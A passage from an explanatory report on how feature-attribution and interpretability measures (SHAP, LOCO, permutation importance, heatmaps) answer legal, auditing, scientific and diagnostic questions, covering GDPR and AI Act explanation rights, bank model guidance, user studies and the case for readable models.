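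An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, including which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a full list of steps would not meet this standard, but the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

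The judgment doesn't mention SHAP or any other attribution method. A list of Shapley values would probably not be enough by itself, because it doesn't show how different data would have changed the result. The lender can find this out by running the model on the changed data, and can then tell the applicant, for example, "Without the bankruptcy, your score would have been 560 instead of 360." Attributions are also an unreliable guide to which data the model used, since a feature that affects the output can have a Shapley value of 0.

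A company can't withhold everything by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling interprets the current GDPR, but a proposal to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness,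 except those for detecting fraud.

The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no such right. One example is when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. Kowalski reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still count as high-risk when a human is involved.

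An attribution would only partly satisfy Article 86, because it explains the score and not the decision. Suppose the loan model gives an applicant 640 points, which is enough to pass, but the officer refuses the loan because a payslip is missing. The Shapley values of the score would not explain the refusal. The lender would have to explain how the officer used the score and what else affected the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

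It is unclear whether people can already use this right. The Austrian social affairs ministry's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, the general date of application of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. The amendment left Article 86 unchanged, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counts the rules that determine which systems are high-risk among those postponed. Because the right depends on this classification, it probably cannot have full effect before December 2027.

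The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption could leave a private lender's existing scoring model outside Article 86 even after December 2027. The GDPR right doesn't depend on either date.

### Approving and auditing a bank's model

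In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

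The guidance divides validation into three parts. A bank assesses whether the model's design is sound, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and monitors it in use. For some models, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" may be a more practical test of the design than an evaluation of its theory. They don't name any measures, but the three parts suggest different choices:

- *Design.* Permutation importance and SHAP summary plots show what the model relies on.
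- *Outcomes.* SAGE and LOCO show which features make predictions more accurate.
- *Monitoring.* A plot of each feature's contribution to the loss over time can reveal a fault that the total loss hides, as it did with the hospital records.

All of these are global measures or combine local scores across many cases. An auditor who looked only at a few explanations of individual loan decisions could miss a fault that affects other applicants.

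A feature with a low global score can still do a lot of harm. Suppose the loan model also subtracts 200 points for a data error that affects one applicant in 1,000. The error indicator's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.4, compared with 40 for income, and its permutation importance is 80, compared with 3,200 for income. But among a million applicants, 1,000 people would lose 200 points. An auditor should therefore also check the largest local scores and the scores within subgroups. A low score for a feature such as postcode doesn't rule out discrimination either, because the model may get the same information from other features.

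### Ranking predictors in science and medicine

Scientists often want to know which variables carry information about an outcome, and may not be interested in any particular model. They need a global measure based on predictiveness, such as LOCO. In a LOCO ranking by Paillard and colleagues, the blood proteins IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2 stood out as predictors of body mass index.

If the models are close to the best possible, a high LOCO score means that a protein adds information beyond the other 49 in the model. The score doesn't show whether IGFBP-1 would still add anything if the 2,872 proteins that the team left out were available too.

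The ranking also can't show whether a protein affects weight or weight affects the protein. Weight plausibly affects IGFBP-1, because people with more body fat tend to have more insulin in their blood, and insulin reduces the liver's production of this protein. A drug company that used the top-ranked proteins as targets could spend years trying to change a consequence of obesity. It would need further evidence, such as an experiment that changes the protein's level.

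For a doctor, the commonest mistake would be to apply the ranking to one patient, whose predicted value needs a local measure.

### Finding shortcuts in image models

Developers use local explanations to find out whether a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case, in which layer-wise relevance propagation was applied to a classifier that recognised horses well. In some photographs, much of the relevance fell on a source tag, a line of text in the corner that appeared in about a fifth of the dataset's horse photographs. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the problem could not be detected from the classifier's test accuracy.

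The heatmaps suggested the shortcut, and the researchers confirmed it by changing the input. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it. They also grouped similar heatmaps automatically, so a person could review a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images.

A global score for each pixel would have been little help, because the same pixel shows grass in one photograph and text in another. The researchers used a model-specific method, but occlusion could also have shown the tag's importance by covering it.

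A developer is more likely to find a shortcut that a model has learned if they first decide what to look for. Valerie Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, compare explanation methods to medical tests, each useful for a well-defined problem. In their example, a data scientist suspects that a model relies on people to detect tennis rackets. The data scientist can test whether the model relies on an object that usually appears with the target, while "debug the model" is too vague to test. An analyst could erase the person from some photographs and the racket from others, then compare the predictions.

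A model can rely on shortcuts even when its heatmaps look normal. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on known artefacts and checked whether explanations would reveal them to somebody who didn't know what to look for. The methods mostly failed, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some heatmaps also pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use.

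### What outsiders can measure

In many of these cases, the person with the question doesn't have the model. A bank that buys a credit score may never receive the code, data or methodology, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges. The agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance. If the bank can only submit applicants' data and receive scores, it has to use model-agnostic measures.

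| Access | Measures available |
|---|---|
| The full model | All four kinds, if the model has the necessary parts, such as gradients or splits |
| Unlimited queries that return a score | Model-agnostic measures, local and global |
| Queries that return only yes or no | The same measures applied to the decision, and searches for changes that reverse it |
| Records of past inputs and outputs | Measures of a substitute model fitted to the records |
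| One decision | None |

Some measures need data as well as queries to the model. Permutation importance and SAGE need cases with known outcomes, and KernelSHAP needs background data to fill in absent features. A bank has data on its own customers, but a journalist or consumer group may have neither kind. Fisher and colleagues were in the fourth position when they studied COMPAS.

A refused loan applicant usually sees only one decision and cannot query the model, so they can't compute any importance measure themselves and depend on the lender, a regulator or a court. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. An authority that obtained the model could use TreeSHAP or gradients.

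Access to the internals matters most when a company has a reason to mislead, since an auditor who can only query the model from outside may not notice that it behaves differently on artificial inputs than on real ones. An auditor who has the model can check that it's the one the company uses for real decisions, and can test it without the company knowing which inputs matter to the audit.

### Do attributions help people?

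A score can be mathematically correct and still not help its reader. The husky experiment with LIME suggested that explanations can help, but it had no control group. Later studies used stricter designs.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after studying explanations. In the main prediction test, they didn't see explanations for the cases they were predicting, since an explanation could have revealed the model's output. The study covered five methods on text and tabular data. LIME clearly helped with tabular data but not with text, and most of the other methods showed no clear benefit. Participants' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them.

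Catching a model's errors is a harder test. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. One group also saw heatmaps as explanations of the predictions. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

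| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 |

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. A hospital therefore can't rely on heatmaps as a safeguard, even when they clearly mark the wrong place. The result may not apply to a short list of reasons for a credit score, which is easier to check than a coloured X-ray.

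Explanations can also make people too willing to follow a model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Teams of people and AI did no better with explanations than with a plain statement of the AI's confidence. Valerie Chen and colleagues therefore recommend trying such simple tools before explanation methods.

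### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions shouldn't need post-hoc explanations. She reasons that if an explanation always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person affected can't tell whether their own case is one of the errors.

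She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. She finds that when the features are meaningful, as in credit or criminal records, and the data are carefully prepared, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, using only age, sex and the number of prior offences. The Rashomon effect is a reason to expect such results, since some of the many near-optimal models are likely to be simple. She proposes banning black boxes for high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

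The argument about unfaithful explanations applies best to surrogates such as LIME, which imitate the model. Permutation importance and TreeSHAP instead summarise one aspect of the model's behaviour. Such a summary can be correct without being complete, but it can still mislead a reader who expects more from it, which is Rudin's practical concern.

For photographs and long texts, a readable model of equal accuracy may not exist. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but people can still misjudge why the network rates two patches as similar. Valerie Chen and colleagues add that readable models need the same scrutiny as post-hoc methods, because their designers also have to specify which question the model should help people answer and show that it does.

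Seeing how a model works doesn't always improve people's judgment. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information.

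Rudin's case for readable models is nevertheless strong in lending, where the data are tables with meaningful columns and the law requires reasons for individual decisions. A lender can train both a readable and a complex model and measure the difference in accuracy. If the difference is negligible, using the readable model avoids errors in estimating the explanation, and the lender can calculate directly how any change in the inputs would affect the prediction. The lender still has to choose a reference to compare each applicant with when it reports its reasons.

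### From question to measure

| Question | Kind of measure | Suitable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant score below others? | Local, either kind | Shapley values with a stated reference |
| What would different data have done to this result? | Local, model-agnostic | Run the model on the changed data |
| What does this model rely on overall? | Global, either kind | Permutation importance, with correlated features in groups |
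| Which variables add information about the outcome? | Global, model-agnostic | LOCO or conditional permutation importance |
| Is this image model using a shortcut? | Local, either kind | Heatmaps, then a test on altered images |
| What does a closed model rely on? | Global, model-agnostic | Permutation importance from queries and known outcomes |
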